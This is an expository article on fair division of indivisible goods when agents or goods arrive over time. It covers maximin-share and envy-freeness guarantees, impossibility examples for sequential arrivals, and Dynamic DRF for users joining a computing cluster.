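# Fair division of indivisible goods when agents or goods arrive and depart over time

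## The problem and the ways of measuring fairness

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who value them differently. Its mathematical form goes back to the 1940s, when Hugo Steinhaus asked how to cut a cake so that each person gets a fair piece. A cake can be cut anywhere, but tents, places on a university course and blocks of computer time have to be allocated whole. Economists and computer scientists have spent much of the past fifteen years working out what fairness can mean for such indivisible goods. Most of that work assumes that everyone with a claim is present when the goods are shared. A newer branch studies cases where people or goods arrive and sometimes leave over time, and the person in charge has to decide without complete information about later arrivals and departures.

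A typical case is a relief depot after a disaster, a motivating example in *Single-or-Sample* (Chawla, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The depot has a fixed stock, and households arrive one at a time, describe their needs, take a bundle of goods and leave. If the staff are generous to early arrivals, later ones may find nothing left, but if they hold back, people leave with too little while useful goods sit in storage. The needs of earlier households are also a poor guide to those of later ones, which may have lost different things.

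### The agent-arrival model

Kulkarni, Mehta and Shahkar (2025), in *Online Fair Division*, were the first to formalize this situation for indivisible goods. A set $M$ of $m$ goods is available from the start, and $n$ agents arrive one at a time. The allocator knows $M$ and $n$ in advance. At step $i$, agent $i$ arrives and reveals her valuation $v_i$, which assigns a non-negative number to every bundle (subset of $M$). The allocator then gives her a bundle $A_i$ of the remaining goods, which she keeps permanently. Fairness to all $n$ agents is judged on the final allocation $(A_1,\dots,A_n)$.

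Under the simplest valuations, called additive, a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods, so a household that values a tent at 8 and a stove at 5 values the pair at 13. An additive valuation is binary if each good is worth 0 or 1. Three wider classes allow goods to interact. Under a submodular valuation, a good never adds more value to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. For example, a second tent may be worth less than the first. An XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive ones. For example, a household that can use its goods to cook or to build a shelter, but not both, values them according to the better use. A subadditive valuation requires only that $v(S\cup T)\le v(S)+v(T)$ for all bundles $S$ and $T$. Every additive valuation is submodular, every submodular one is XOS, and every XOS one is subadditive.

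Researchers vary the basic model in several ways.

- The allocator may know nothing about future valuations, or may hold a list of $k$ possible valuation functions, called types, one of which each arriving agent will turn out to have.
- An opponent may choose the agents and their order so as to do the most damage, or chance may draw each agent's type independently from a probability distribution.
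- The allocator may have the power to move goods after handing them out. *Fair Division in a Variable Setting*, discussed in *Fair Division in a Variable Setting* (2024) for changing groups of agents and items, permits such moves as long as none of them creates a new unfairness.
- Agents may stay on after receiving their goods, or leave and free up what they held.
- The objects may be burdens. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MMS Allocation for Chores with Online Agent Arrivals*, consider volunteers who arrive in turn at a campus event, where the organiser must find a taker for every task.
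- The agents may be fixed while the goods arrive, as when donations reach a food bank and each must go to a charity at once. This is the item-arrival model.

### Measuring fairness on a small example

Suppose the depot has four goods left and two households to serve, with these additive valuations:

| | Tent | Stove | Blanket | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
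| Agent 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The two classical standards are envy-freeness and proportionality. An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to her own, so that for all $i$ and $j$

$$v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j).$$

It is proportional if each agent gets at least an equal fraction of her total value:

$$v_i(A_i)\ge \frac{v_i(M)}{n}.$$

With additive valuations, envy-freeness implies proportionality, because an agent who values no other bundle above her own must value her own at no less than the average. The converse holds for two agents but not for three, because an agent may value her bundle at exactly a third of the total and still value another agent's bundle more.

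No division of these four goods meets either standard. Each agent needs a bundle worth at least 10. Agent 1 reaches 10 only with the tent and at least one other good, or with all three of the other goods. That leaves agent 2 with either at most two goods worth 4 each or only the tent, so her bundle is worth at most 8.

Envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, therefore tolerates envy that a single good explains. For every pair of agents $i$ and $j$ with $A_j$ not empty, there must be some good $g$ in $A_j$ such that

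$$v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\}).$$

Nobody actually removes the good; the removal is only part of the test. Proportionality up to one good, or PROP1, makes a similar allowance. An agent who falls short of her proportional share must be able to reach it with one more good $g$ from outside her bundle:

$$v_i(A_i\cup\{g\})\ge \frac{v_i(M)}{n}.$$

The maximin share, or MMS, which the economist Eric Budish introduced in 2011, starts from a thought experiment. An agent divides all the goods into $n$ bundles, knowing that she will receive the worst of them. Her maximin share is the most she can secure in this way:

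$$\mathrm{MMS}_i=\max_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)}\ \min_{j}\ v_i(P_j),$$

where the maximum runs over all divisions of $M$ into $n$ bundles. Agent 1 does best by putting the tent with the lamp (11) and the stove with the blanket (9), so her maximin share is 9. Every bundle is worth a multiple of 4 to agent 2, who cannot split 20 more evenly than 12 and 8, and her maximin share is 8. As Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, note, the maximin share never exceeds the proportional share, because the worst bundle in a division is worth no more than the average one. An allocation is $\alpha$-MMS if every agent receives at least the fraction $\alpha$ of her maximin share.

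Three allocations of the depot's goods show how far apart these standards lie.

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Own values | EF1 | PROP1 | Lowest fraction of MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, lamp | Stove, blanket | 11 and 8 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Stove, lamp | Tent, blanket | 8 and 12 | Yes | Yes | 8/9 |
| Lamp | Tent, stove, blanket | 3 and 16 | No | Yes | 1/3 |

If agent 1 gets the tent and lamp, agent 2 values that bundle at 12 and her own at 8. Without the tent, agent 1's bundle would be worth only 4 to her, so the allocation is EF1. If agent 1 gets the stove and lamp instead, removing the tent again eliminates the envy, but agent 2's bundle is worth 8 to her, less than the 9 she could have secured by dividing the goods herself. A household that leaves with only a lamp still satisfies PROP1, because adding the tent would raise the value of its bundle from 3 to 11. It fails EF1 because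 it would value agent 2's bundle at 9 even without the tent.

PROP1 therefore guarantees little when one good is worth a great deal. EF1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the good excluded from the comparison could be as valuable as a house.

When agents arrive in turn, the maximin share has a practical advantage over EF1. An agent's maximin share depends only on her own valuation, the original stock and $n$, so the allocator can compute it, at least approximately, when she arrives. EF1 also depends on the bundles of agents who have not yet arrived. When goods arrive over time instead, the maximin share loses this advantage because the allocator cannot compute it until the last good arrives.

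For tasks, agents have costs instead of values. An agent's maximin share is then the smallest possible cost of the costliest bundle when the tasks are divided among the agents, and an $\alpha$-MMS allocation, now with $\alpha\ge 1$, gives each agent a bundle that costs her at most $\alpha$ times her share.

### What is attainable when everyone is present

When all the agents are present, EF1 is easy to achieve. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), describes how Round-Robin does this by having the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. In the depot example, agent 1 takes the tent, agent 2 the stove, agent 1 the blanket and agent 2 the lamp.

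A short proof shows that the result is EF1 for additive valuations. An agent who picks earlier in the order never envies one who picks later, because she chooses first in each round. The later agent may envy the earlier one, but this envy disappears if we remove the first good the earlier agent took, because the later agent then chooses first in each round of the remaining process.

A second procedure, envy-cycle elimination, works for any valuations under which extra goods never make an agent worse off. It gives each new good to an agent whom nobody envies. If every agent is envied, some of them must form a cycle in which each envies the next, and giving each the bundle she envies makes them all better off. Both procedures run quickly, and for additive valuations PROP1 allocations also always exist and are quick to compute. Both procedures require agents to stay, because an agent who has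 left with her bundle cannot take another turn or swap bundles.

With two agents, both can get their maximin share if one divides the goods and the other chooses. Agent 1 would put the tent and lamp in one bundle and the stove and blanket in the other. Agent 2 would take the tent and lamp, worth 12 to her, and leave agent 1 with a bundle worth exactly her maximin share of 9. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang showed that with three or more agents, an allocation that gives everyone her full maximin share may not exist, even when valuations are additive. This can happen because each agent may secure her share through a different division of the goods, and these divisions can be incompatible.

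An allocator can still always guarantee every agent a constant fraction of her maximin share, and the argument for one half shows how it helps to see all the agents at once. If we scale the valuations so that each agent's maximin share is 1, then each agent values all the goods together at $n$ or more.

1. If some agent values a single good at more than 1/2, give it to her and let her leave. This does no harm to the others, because taking away one agent and one good never lowers anyone else's maximin share. Repeat until no such good remains.
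2. Put the remaining goods into a bag one by one until some agent values the bag at 1/2 or more, and give it to her. To everyone else the bag was worth less than 1/2 before the last good went in, and that good added at most 1/2, so each of them loses less than 1.
3. Start a new bag and repeat. Whenever $n'$ agents remain, each of them values the remaining goods at no less than $n'$, so there is enough for the last agent too.

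The second step works because the bag goes to whichever agent is satisfied first. At the depot, only one household is at the counter. The staff can fill a bag until it satisfies that household, but they cannot tell whether the bag is already worth far more to someone who will come next week.

The best proven fraction rose over a decade of work, with 2/3, 3/4 and 10/13 among the records. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) proves 7/9, now the best fraction that holds for every number of agents with additive valuations. Huang and Zhou also verified their main results in the proof checker Lean. Computing a maximin share exactly is hard, so their algorithm first aims to give each agent 7/9 of her proportional share, which is easy to compute and never less than her maximin share. If a run ends with some agent unserved, her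 target must have been above her maximin share, so the algorithm lowers it and starts again.

Proofs like this one rely on the fact that, when all agents are present, it is enough to solve the case in which they all rank the goods in the same order. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this simplification can't be used once bundles are irrevocable.

Ezra and Garbuz constructed a case with four agents and eleven goods in which every allocation leaves someone with at most 20/21 of her maximin share, improving the previous bound of 39/40. The best universal fraction for additive goods therefore lies between 7/9 and 20/21. For tasks, the best known general guarantee is 13/11 times the maximin share, and no guarantee below 31/30 is possible.

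These limits come from small groups. In November 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, and Feige and Grinberg, in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, independently proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$, a $(1-\varepsilon)$-MMS allocation of additive goods always exists when the number of agents $n$ is large enough. Lin and colleagues also proved the corresponding result for tasks.

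For goods, they first give agents fractions of bundles that are each worth nearly a full maximin share, then check how much of the valuable stock is left unused. If much is left, they can turn the fractions into whole bundles for nearly everyone and serve the few remaining agents from the surplus. If little is left, almost all the agents must place nearly all their value on the same set of goods, so they can plan bundles for whole groups of similar agents. However, Ezra and Garbuz showed that for every large $n$ there are cases in which the shortfall from a full maximin share is at least of order $1/(\log n)^2$.

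In a large group with additive valuations, indivisibility by itself reduces the fraction of MMS that can be guaranteed very little. If an allocator who serves many agents in turn can guarantee only a small fraction of MMS, the cause is the order of decisions and the lack of information.

The fraction of MMS that can be guaranteed also depends on the class of valuations. By 2022 researchers had proved that 1/3 of MMS is always attainable for submodular valuations and 1/4.6 for XOS ones. For unrestricted valuations, no positive fraction can be guaranteed, as an example with two agents and four goods shows. Agent 1 values a bundle at 1 if it contains goods 1 and 2 or goods 3 and 4, and at 0 otherwise. Agent 2's valuation is the same except that its pairs are goods 1 and 3 and goods 2 and 4. Each agent has a maximin share of 1, but giving either agent one of its pairs takes a good from each of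 the other's pairs, so the other agent gets value 0.

### Adversaries and lotteries

A worst-case guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of arrivals. Theorists imagine that an adversary chooses the sequence, and which guarantees are possible can depend on what the adversary sees. An adaptive adversary chooses each new agent after seeing the bundles handed out so far. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix the whole sequence before the algorithm makes any random choices.

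The distinction between adaptive and oblivious adversaries matters only if the allocator randomizes. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge, 2026) explains why in the item-arrival model, and the same reasoning applies to arriving agents. An oblivious adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can compute its choices in advance and fix the same sequence that an adaptive adversary would produce. It cannot do this when the algorithm's choices depend on random draws that it cannot predict.

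The oblivious adversary is the better model when a flood has already determined what each household lost, because the households' needs may follow any pattern but do not respond to the depot's random choices. If people hear what the depot has been giving out and change their requests, the adaptive adversary is the better model.

A lottery's fairness can be judged before the draw or by its outcome. Suppose the depot tosses a fair coin for each of the four goods. Each household then receives goods worth 10 in expectation, exactly its proportional share, and the staff don't need to know anyone's preferences. Yet with probability 1/8, one household gets all four goods and the other gets nothing. Fairness on average, called ex-ante fairness in the literature, is therefore easy to achieve even when agents arrive in turn. Most work on arriving agents pursues the harder goal of an ex-post guarantee,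 which applies to the allocation people actually receive.

An ex-post guarantee may hold with some probability for each agent separately or for all agents at once, and the second is stronger. If each of 50 households has an independent 95% chance of a decent bundle, the chance that all 50 get one is about 8%. Chawla and colleagues therefore use the stronger property, calling an algorithm $(\alpha,\beta)$-competitive if, with probability at least $\beta$, every agent in the same run receives at least $\alpha$ times her maximin share. Cohen and colleagues also study an average, but they find the worst-off agent in each outcome before averaging, so one household's good luck cannot make up for another's bad luck.

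### A gap in the literature

Most early work on fair division over time dealt with arriving goods, or with arriving agents who share something divisible. Amanatidis and colleagues wrote in their 2022 survey that the model with a fixed stock of goods and agents who come and go "has not been considered for indivisible resources", partly because positive results are so hard to obtain. They supported the point about difficulty by citing a 2014 paper on users who join a shared computing cluster, where the resources are divisible.

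Kulkarni and colleagues quoted that sentence in 2025 to describe the gap they meant to fill. Much of the later work is very recent. Li and colleagues' work on volunteers and Chawla and colleagues' lottery algorithm both date from September 2026, and *Randomized Algorithm for MMS Allocation of Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* (2026) appeared a month later. Still, the survey's pessimism was justified. Kulkarni and colleagues first showed that an allocator who knows nothing about later valuations cannot guarantee any fixed positive fraction of MMS, even with only two agents.

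## Two agents who arrive one after the other

One example is enough for the proof. A depot holds 100 goods for two agents, and agent 1 values each good at 1. She could divide the goods into two bundles of 50, so her maximin share is 50. Suppose the allocator gives her two or more goods and she leaves. Agent 2 may then value only two goods, at 1 each, both of which agent 1 took. Agent 2's maximin share is 1, because she could divide the 100 goods into two bundles with one of these two goods in each, but she values none of the remaining goods.

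| Size of agent 1's bundle | Agent 1's fraction of MMS | Agent 2's fraction of MMS in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues use this sudden drop to rule out every fixed fraction. Choose any $\alpha>0$, however small, and an even number of goods $m>2/\alpha$. If agent 1 values every good at 1, her maximin share is $m/2$, and

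$$\alpha\cdot\frac{m}{2}>1.$$

An allocator who promises $\alpha$-MMS must therefore give her at least two goods. A deterministic rule always gives this agent the same bundle, so the second agent might value only two goods, both in that bundle, and get nothing she values. With 202 goods, for example, no deterministic rule can guarantee even 1% of MMS. Knowing agent 1's valuation in advance doesn't help, nor does knowing that agent 2 will value exactly two goods, unless the allocator also knows something about which two.

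A cautious allocator can still guarantee each agent at least a small fraction of her maximin share by giving agent 1 her favourite good and agent 2 the rest. Agent 2 gets at least her maximin share, since only one agent and one good have gone. Agent 1's favourite good is worth at least $1/m$ of her total value, and her maximin share is at most half her total, so she gets at least $2/m$ of her maximin share. For two agents with additive valuations and an even number $m$ of goods, $2/m$ is therefore the best possible guarantee. It falls as the number of goods grows, from 2% for 100 goods to 0.2% for 1,000.

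Adding agents doesn't remove the problem. With five agents and 100 goods, agent 1's maximin share is 20. If she gets even two goods, the other four agents may all value only the same five goods, including those two. Each of the four then has a maximin share of 1, but only three of the five goods remain, so at least one of them gets nothing she values.

The argument relies on agent 1's bundle being predictable. If the allocator drew ten goods at random for agent 1, they would include both of agent 2's goods less than 1% of the time. Chawla and colleagues note, however, that lotteries don't give this protection against an adaptive adversary. Li and colleagues describe the counterpart for tasks, which is milder because, with two agents, neither can bear more than twice her maximin share.

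### EF1 and PROP1

In a footnote, Kulkarni and colleagues extend the example to EF1 and PROP1. The extension to EF1 works if the allocator has to hand out every good. Without that condition, EF1 is trivial because nobody envies anyone if all the goods stay unallocated, as Amanatidis and colleagues point out.

With 100 goods, agent 1 needs at least 50 for EF1. If she had 49, agent 2 would have 51, and removing one would still leave 50. But agent 2 may value only two goods, both in agent 1's bundle. Agent 2's own bundle is then worth 0 to her, while agent 1's is worth 1 even without one of the two goods, so EF1 fails. A weaker version could require each agent's bundle to be worth at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the other's after the removal. Agent 1 could still have no more than one good, because agent 2 might value only two goods in any larger bundle. Agent 1 would compare her one good with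 98 others, so $\alpha$ could be at most 1/98.

A violation of PROP1 requires a second agent who values more than two goods. If she values only two, her total value is 2 and her proportional share is 1. Even if agent 1 has taken both goods, adding either of them to her bundle brings her to 1, so her bundle satisfies PROP1 although it is worthless to her. If she values three goods and agent 1 has taken them all, PROP1 fails, because her proportional share is 1.5 and one more good brings her only to 1. The gap can be much wider, since agent 1 needs at least 49 goods for PROP1 and agent 2 may value exactly those 49. Her proportional share is then 24.5, and one more good still brings her only to 1.

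The allocator could aim for a fraction of the PROP1 target instead. Suppose agent 1 gets $s$ of the $m$ goods. One more good would bring her to $2(s+1)/m$ of her proportional share. If agent 2 values exactly those $s$ goods, one more good would bring her to only $2/s$ of hers. With 100 goods, giving agent 1 about ten is the best compromise and brings both agents to at least a fifth of the target. In general, the best fraction is about $2/\sqrt m$. This falls more slowly than the $2/m$ for MMS but still tends to zero, so the footnote's conclusion also holds for PROP1 once the second agent values more goods.

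### Why divisible goods are easier

None of this happens if the goods are divisible, like sacks of rice or hours of electricity, and half of a good is worth half as much as the whole. The allocator can give each arriving agent $1/n$ of every good. With additive valuations, agent $i$'s bundle is worth

$$v_i(A_i)=\sum_{g\in M}\frac{v_i(g)}{n}=\frac{v_i(M)}{n},$$

which is exactly her proportional share. All the bundles are identical, so nobody envies anyone. The allocator needs to know how many agents will come but nothing about what they want. In the example, agent 2 would find half of each of her two goods waiting for her.

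Agent 1 can take only one whole good and still be certain to leave agent 2 with a positive fraction of her maximin share. Any larger bundle, such as 50 of the 100 goods, which are worth half the total to agent 1, may contain everything that agent 2 values.

According to *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* (2025), dividing even a few goods avoids most strong impossibility results when goods arrive over time. It helps only a little when agents arrive over time. If the depot could divide ten of its 100 goods, agent 1 could have at most those ten and one indivisible good, because any two indivisible goods might be the only ones that agent 2 values. Agent 1 would get at most 11 out of her maximin share of 50.

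### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Irrevocable decisions alone don't prevent a fair division. If the allocator knows agent 2's valuation from the start, it can divide the goods into two bundles as evenly as possible by that valuation and let agent 1 choose one when she arrives. Agent 1 gets at least half her total value, and either bundle gives agent 2 her maximin share. In the example, the allocator would put one of agent 2's two goods in each half of the stock.

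Knowing just one of the two goods that agent 2 values is enough, because the allocator can set that good aside and give agent 1 any 50 of the others. Both agents then get their full maximin share. Knowing only that agent 2's maximin share is 1 does not help. That kind of information does help when the agents are fixed and goods arrive one at a time. *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice* (Berlin, Eden and Feldman, 2026) shows that an allocator who knows both agents' maximin shares in advance can guarantee each of them about 59% of their share. In that model, the allocator sees what each good is worth to both agents before giving it away.

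The allocator also does not need to know agent 2's valuation in advance if it can take back enough of the goods it has handed out. Suppose agent 1 takes 50 goods, and agent 2 turns out to value only two goods, both among those 50. If the allocator can swap one of the two for a good still in the depot, agent 2 gets her maximin share of 1 and agent 1 still has 50 goods.

Agent 2 might instead value only the 50 goods in agent 1's bundle. Her maximin share would then be 25, and she would need 25 swaps to reach it. If fewer swaps are allowed, the allocator has to give agent 1 a smaller bundle at the start. The best guarantees for a first agent who values all 100 goods equally are as follows.

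| Swaps available | Goods agent 1 takes | Fraction of MMS for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/50 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2/5 |
| 9 | 30 | 3/5 |
| 16 | 40 | 4/5 |
| 25 | 50 | 1 |

With one swap, the worst case is an agent 2 who values exactly the ten goods that agent 1 holds. Her maximin share is 5 and the swap brings her one good, while agent 1 keeps ten goods against a maximin share of 50. A single swap raises the guarantee tenfold. With $r$ swaps and $m$ goods, the guaranteed fraction is about $2\sqrt{r/m}$, up to a maximum of 1. If $r$ is fixed, this fraction falls toward zero as $m$ grows, so the allocator needs a number of swaps proportional to $m$ to keep it constant.

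When goods arrive over time, researchers usually avoid negative results by allowing a limited number of reallocations or by bounding the values of the goods, as Amanatidis and colleagues explain. A bound on values seems promising here too, because agent 2 can easily lose everything when she values only two goods. Suppose no good is worth more than 5% of an agent's total value, so every agent values at least 20 goods. With 100 goods, the allocator can give agent 1 her ten favourites. Agent 2 then loses at most half her total value, so she still gets her maximin share, and agent 1 gets at least a fifth of her own maximin share.

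With 1,000 goods, the same bound guarantees very little. A bundle of 20 goods gives agent 1 only 4% of her maximin share of 500, and agent 2 may value only those 20. The bound would have to tighten as the number of goods grows. If no good may be worth more than $2/m$ of an agent's total value, the allocator can always give agent 1 her favourite quarter of the goods, which gives her at least half her maximin share and still leaves agent 2 all of hers. The problem therefore arises when agent 1 spreads her value over all the goods and agent 2 may value only a set no larger than agent 1's bundle.

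The order of arrival matters for the same reason. If the agent who values two goods arrived first, the allocator could give her one of them and keep 99 goods for the agent who values everything.

### Why the tools for the static problem fail

When both agents are present, cut-and-choose gives each her full maximin share. The procedure does not work when they arrive one after the other. If agent 1 divides the goods, she has to leave with a bundle before agent 2 can choose. If agent 1 chooses, someone must first divide the goods according to agent 2's valuation, which nobody knows.

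For larger groups, the allocator also can no longer simplify the problem to ordered instances, in which all the agents rank the goods in the same order but may value them differently. Bouveret and Lemaître showed that these are the hardest cases for MMS when everyone is present. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) explains that, intuitively, fairness becomes harder to guarantee as the agents' interests conflict more.

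The proof turns any instance into an ordered one and back.

1. Sort each agent's values from highest to lowest, and pretend that everyone agrees which good is the most valuable, which comes second, and so on.
2. Divide these imaginary goods fairly.
3. Go down the list. Whoever holds the imaginary good in position $j$ picks her favourite among the real goods that remain.

At position $j$, only $j-1$ real goods have been taken, so at least one of the agent's top $j$ goods remains. She therefore gets a real good worth at least as much to her as the imaginary one.

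The last step requires the agents to take turns. In the example, the allocator might give agent 1 the first imaginary good and agent 2 the second. After agent 1 picks one real good, at least one of the two that agent 2 values is still available, and agent 2 takes it before agent 1 picks again. But if agent 2 has not arrived yet, agent 1 has to make all her picks at once and may take both of the goods that agent 2 values.

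The static problem is hardest when agents agree, but agreement can make the problem easier when agents arrive in turn, where the difficulty is that later agents may want something quite different. Suppose both agents rank the goods in the same order and the allocator knows that order in advance. The allocator can give agent 1 the goods in positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and agent 2 the rest. Round-Robin would produce the same division, so the division is EF1, and agent 1, who picks first, gets at least half her total value. Agent 2 gets at least half her maximin share. She has at least half the value of everything except the top good, and her maximin share can't exceed that value, because one of the two bundles in any division lacks the top good.

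Without ordered instances, the allocator also loses some ways of simplifying the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that it can still let a satisfied agent leave with one good, but that reductions involving larger bundles no longer apply. For example, in an ordered instance with two agents, agent 1 can leave with the second and third most valuable goods if they satisfy her. This is safe for agent 2 because, in her best division of the goods, two of the top three must be in the same bundle, and they are worth at least as much to her as the second and third. Swapping those two for the second and third cannot lower the value of the other bundle, which then contains neither of the goods that agent 1 takes. The reduction is unsafe when the agents rank the goods differently, because agent 1's second and third goods may be the only two that agent 2 values.

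Bag-filling, the method used above to guarantee half of MMS when everyone is present, has a similar problem. If both agents in the example were present and each one's target were half of her maximin share, agent 2 would immediately take one of her two goods and leave 99 for agent 1. If agent 1 is alone, the allocator has to put 25 goods into the bag to reach her target, and these may include both of agent 2's goods.

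A list of possible valuations would show the allocator which bags could matter to later agents. But Kulkarni and colleagues note that the allocator still wouldn't know whether to save such a bag for an agent who may never come. Zhou (2026) shows in *An Order-Optimal Square-Root Bound for Online Maximin Share Allocation with Known Types* that a list of just seven possible valuations of four goods can prevent any deterministic rule from guaranteeing each of two agents more than half their maximin share.

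## Users joining a computing cluster

The 2014 paper that the 2022 survey cited on how hard positive results are to obtain belongs to an older line of work on dividing divisible resources among arriving agents. That work began with *Online cake cutting* (Walsh 2011), which uses the example of an office birthday where colleagues arrive at different times and some have to leave early. The host knows how many people will come but has to start cutting the cake before everyone is there.

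Unlike rice or electricity, a cake can vary from one part to another, with icing in one place and fruit in another. The last person to arrive may value only what someone else has already taken, as with indivisible goods, so Walsh concluded that no procedure can guarantee proportionality or envy-freeness.

In an earlier version of the work, *Online Cake Cutting* (2010), Walsh proposed a weaker standard called forward envy-freeness. An agent may envy slices that other agents received before she arrived, but not slices that they receive afterwards. Giving the whole cake to the first arrival meets this standard, because nobody receives anything later.

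Walsh also adapted cut-and-choose. The first arrival cuts a slice and waits for the second, who either takes it and leaves or declines it, in which case the first takes it and leaves. Whoever is left cuts a slice for the next arrival. Cautious agents each get a fair share of the cake that remained when they arrived, but forward envy is still possible. In one of Walsh's examples, the first of four agents leaves with a slice worth a quarter of the cake to her, and the last agent gets a slice that the first values at two thirds.

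### Uniform resources in fixed proportions

Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *No Agent Left Behind*, replaced the cake with several uniform resources, such as the processors and memory of a cluster that university faculty share. Each user wants to run as many copies as possible of one task, which needs the resources in fixed proportions. Economists call these Leontief preferences.

*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. User 1's task needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and user 2's task needs 3 processors and 1 GB. If user 1 has 3 processors and 12 GB, she can run three tasks, and a fourth processor would be useless to her without more memory. Her task takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource, the one she needs the largest fraction of.

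Kash and colleagues scale each user's demands so that the dominant resource has demand 1. User 1's demands for processors and memory become $(1/2,1)$. If $d_{ir}$ is user $i$'s scaled demand for resource $r$ and $A_{ir}$ is the fraction of that resource she holds, her utility is

$$u_i(A_i)=\min_r \frac{A_{ir}}{d_{ir}}.$$

A user's dominant share is the fraction of her dominant resource that she can put to use. User 1's dominant share is 12/18, or 2/3.

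The number of users $n$ is known in advance. Users arrive one at a time, report their demands and never leave. The cluster can give a user more resources later but cannot take any back, which makes sense if users commit their resources to long projects or use them up. A household at the relief depot, by contrast, receives everything in one visit.

Kash and colleagues wanted a mechanism with four properties.

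- Sharing incentives: from the moment she arrives, each user likes her bundle at least as much as $1/n$ of every resource. This is a natural requirement if all the users contributed equally to the cluster.
- Envy-freeness, now required at every step among the users present.
- Strategyproofness: no user can do better at any step by misreporting her demands, whatever the others report.
- Dynamic Pareto optimality, or DPO: after $k$ users have arrived, no division of a $k/n$ fraction of each resource among them would make one better off and none worse off.

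Ordinary Pareto optimality would force the cluster to give away everything useful at the first step, leaving nothing for later users. Dynamic Pareto optimality (DPO) requires only that the users who are present use their collective entitlement efficiently. If nobody holds resources she can't use, DPO holds exactly when, at every step $k$, the cluster has given out at least $k/n$ of some resource.

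Sharing incentives require the cluster to give out at most $k/n$ of each resource by step $k$. If it gave out more, all the remaining users might have that resource as their dominant one, and there would not be enough left to give each of them $1/n$. A mechanism that wastes nothing and satisfies both properties must therefore give out exactly $k/n$ of some resource and no more than $k/n$ of any other.

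When all users are present from the start, dominant resource fairness (DRF) achieves sharing incentives, envy-freeness, strategyproofness and ordinary Pareto optimality together. DRF, which Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, raises every user's dominant share at the same rate until some resource runs out. In the example with 9 processors, user 1 gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so each has a dominant share of 2/3.

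### Why envy-freeness conflicts with DPO

Kash and colleagues prove that when users arrive over time, no mechanism satisfies both envy-freeness and dynamic Pareto optimality (DPO) if there are at least three users and two resources.

1. Users 1 and 2 arrive with demands $(1,1/9)$ and $(1/9,1)$. They are entitled to 2/3 of each resource between them.
2. Their demands fit together well. If each had a dominant share of 3/5, they would use
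$$\frac35+\frac19\cdot\frac35=\frac23$$
of each resource, which is exactly their entitlement.
3. If both had less than 3/5, this division would make both better off, so DPO would fail. At least one of them must have 3/5 or more. Suppose it is user 1.
4. User 3 arrives with demands $(1,1/9)$, the same as user 1's. At most 2/5 of the first resource remains, so she envies user 1.

If the cluster favours user 2 instead, user 3 may arrive with user 2's demands. The proof extends to $n > 3$ users, with a threshold of $9/(5n)$ in place of 3/5. The proof does not involve the sharing-incentives property or lying by users.

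The conflict arises because no one knows at step 2 which of the first two users the third will resemble. If user 3 were certain to have user 1's demands, the cluster could give user 1 a dominant share of about 46% and user 2 about 62%. This would satisfy DPO at step 2 and leave enough for user 3 to match user 1's share.

Dropping either envy-freeness or DPO makes the remaining properties easy to achieve. A mechanism that gives each arriving user $1/n$ of every resource satisfies every property except DPO. Without envy-freeness, a mechanism can give each new user a dominant share of $1/n and give user 1 whatever else must be allocated to satisfy DPO. Kash and colleagues call this second mechanism Dynamic Dictatorship. They found neither mechanism attractive, so they relaxed each property instead of dropping it.

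### Tolerating envy of earlier arrivals

Their first relaxation, dynamic envy-freeness, allows a user to envy someone who arrived before her, provided that the other user has received nothing since she arrived. A newcomer may arrive too late to share in earlier allocations, but the cluster can't add to a bundle she already envies.

A mechanism called Dynamic DRF satisfies this standard. When user $k$ arrives, it begins with what everyone already holds and raises the lowest dominant share. Once that share reaches the next lowest, it raises both together, and so on. It stops when the users hold $k/n$ of some resource. If $x_i^k$ is user $i$'s dominant share after step $k$, the mechanism solves this linear program:

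$$\max M^k\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i^k\ge M^k,\quad x_i^k\ge x_i^{k-1},\quad \sum_{i\le k}x_i^k\,d_{ir}\le\frac{k}{n}.$$

The first two conditions apply to every user present and the third to every resource. Sharing incentives hold because the cluster can always leave earlier users' allocations unchanged and give the newcomer a dominant share of $1/n$. DPO holds because the mechanism keeps allocating until some resource reaches its limit. Dynamic envy-freeness holds because a user can envy only someone with a larger dominant share, and the mechanism adds resources only to the smallest shares.

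In the three-user example, user 1 first gets a dominant share of 1/3. When user 2 arrives, both users' dominant shares rise to 3/5. User 3 then gets only 1/3, because the earlier users already hold two thirds of the resource she needs most.

The order of arrival makes a large difference. Suppose the two users with demands $(1,1/9)$ arrive first and the one with demands $(1/9,1)$ arrives last. The first two have 1/3 each until the third arrives, when all three each get 9/19, or about 47%. With the same order of arrival, Dynamic Dictatorship would raise user 1 to 63% when the third user arrives and leave user 2, who has identical demands, at 33%. That violates dynamic envy-freeness, because user 1 received the extra resources after user 2 arrived.

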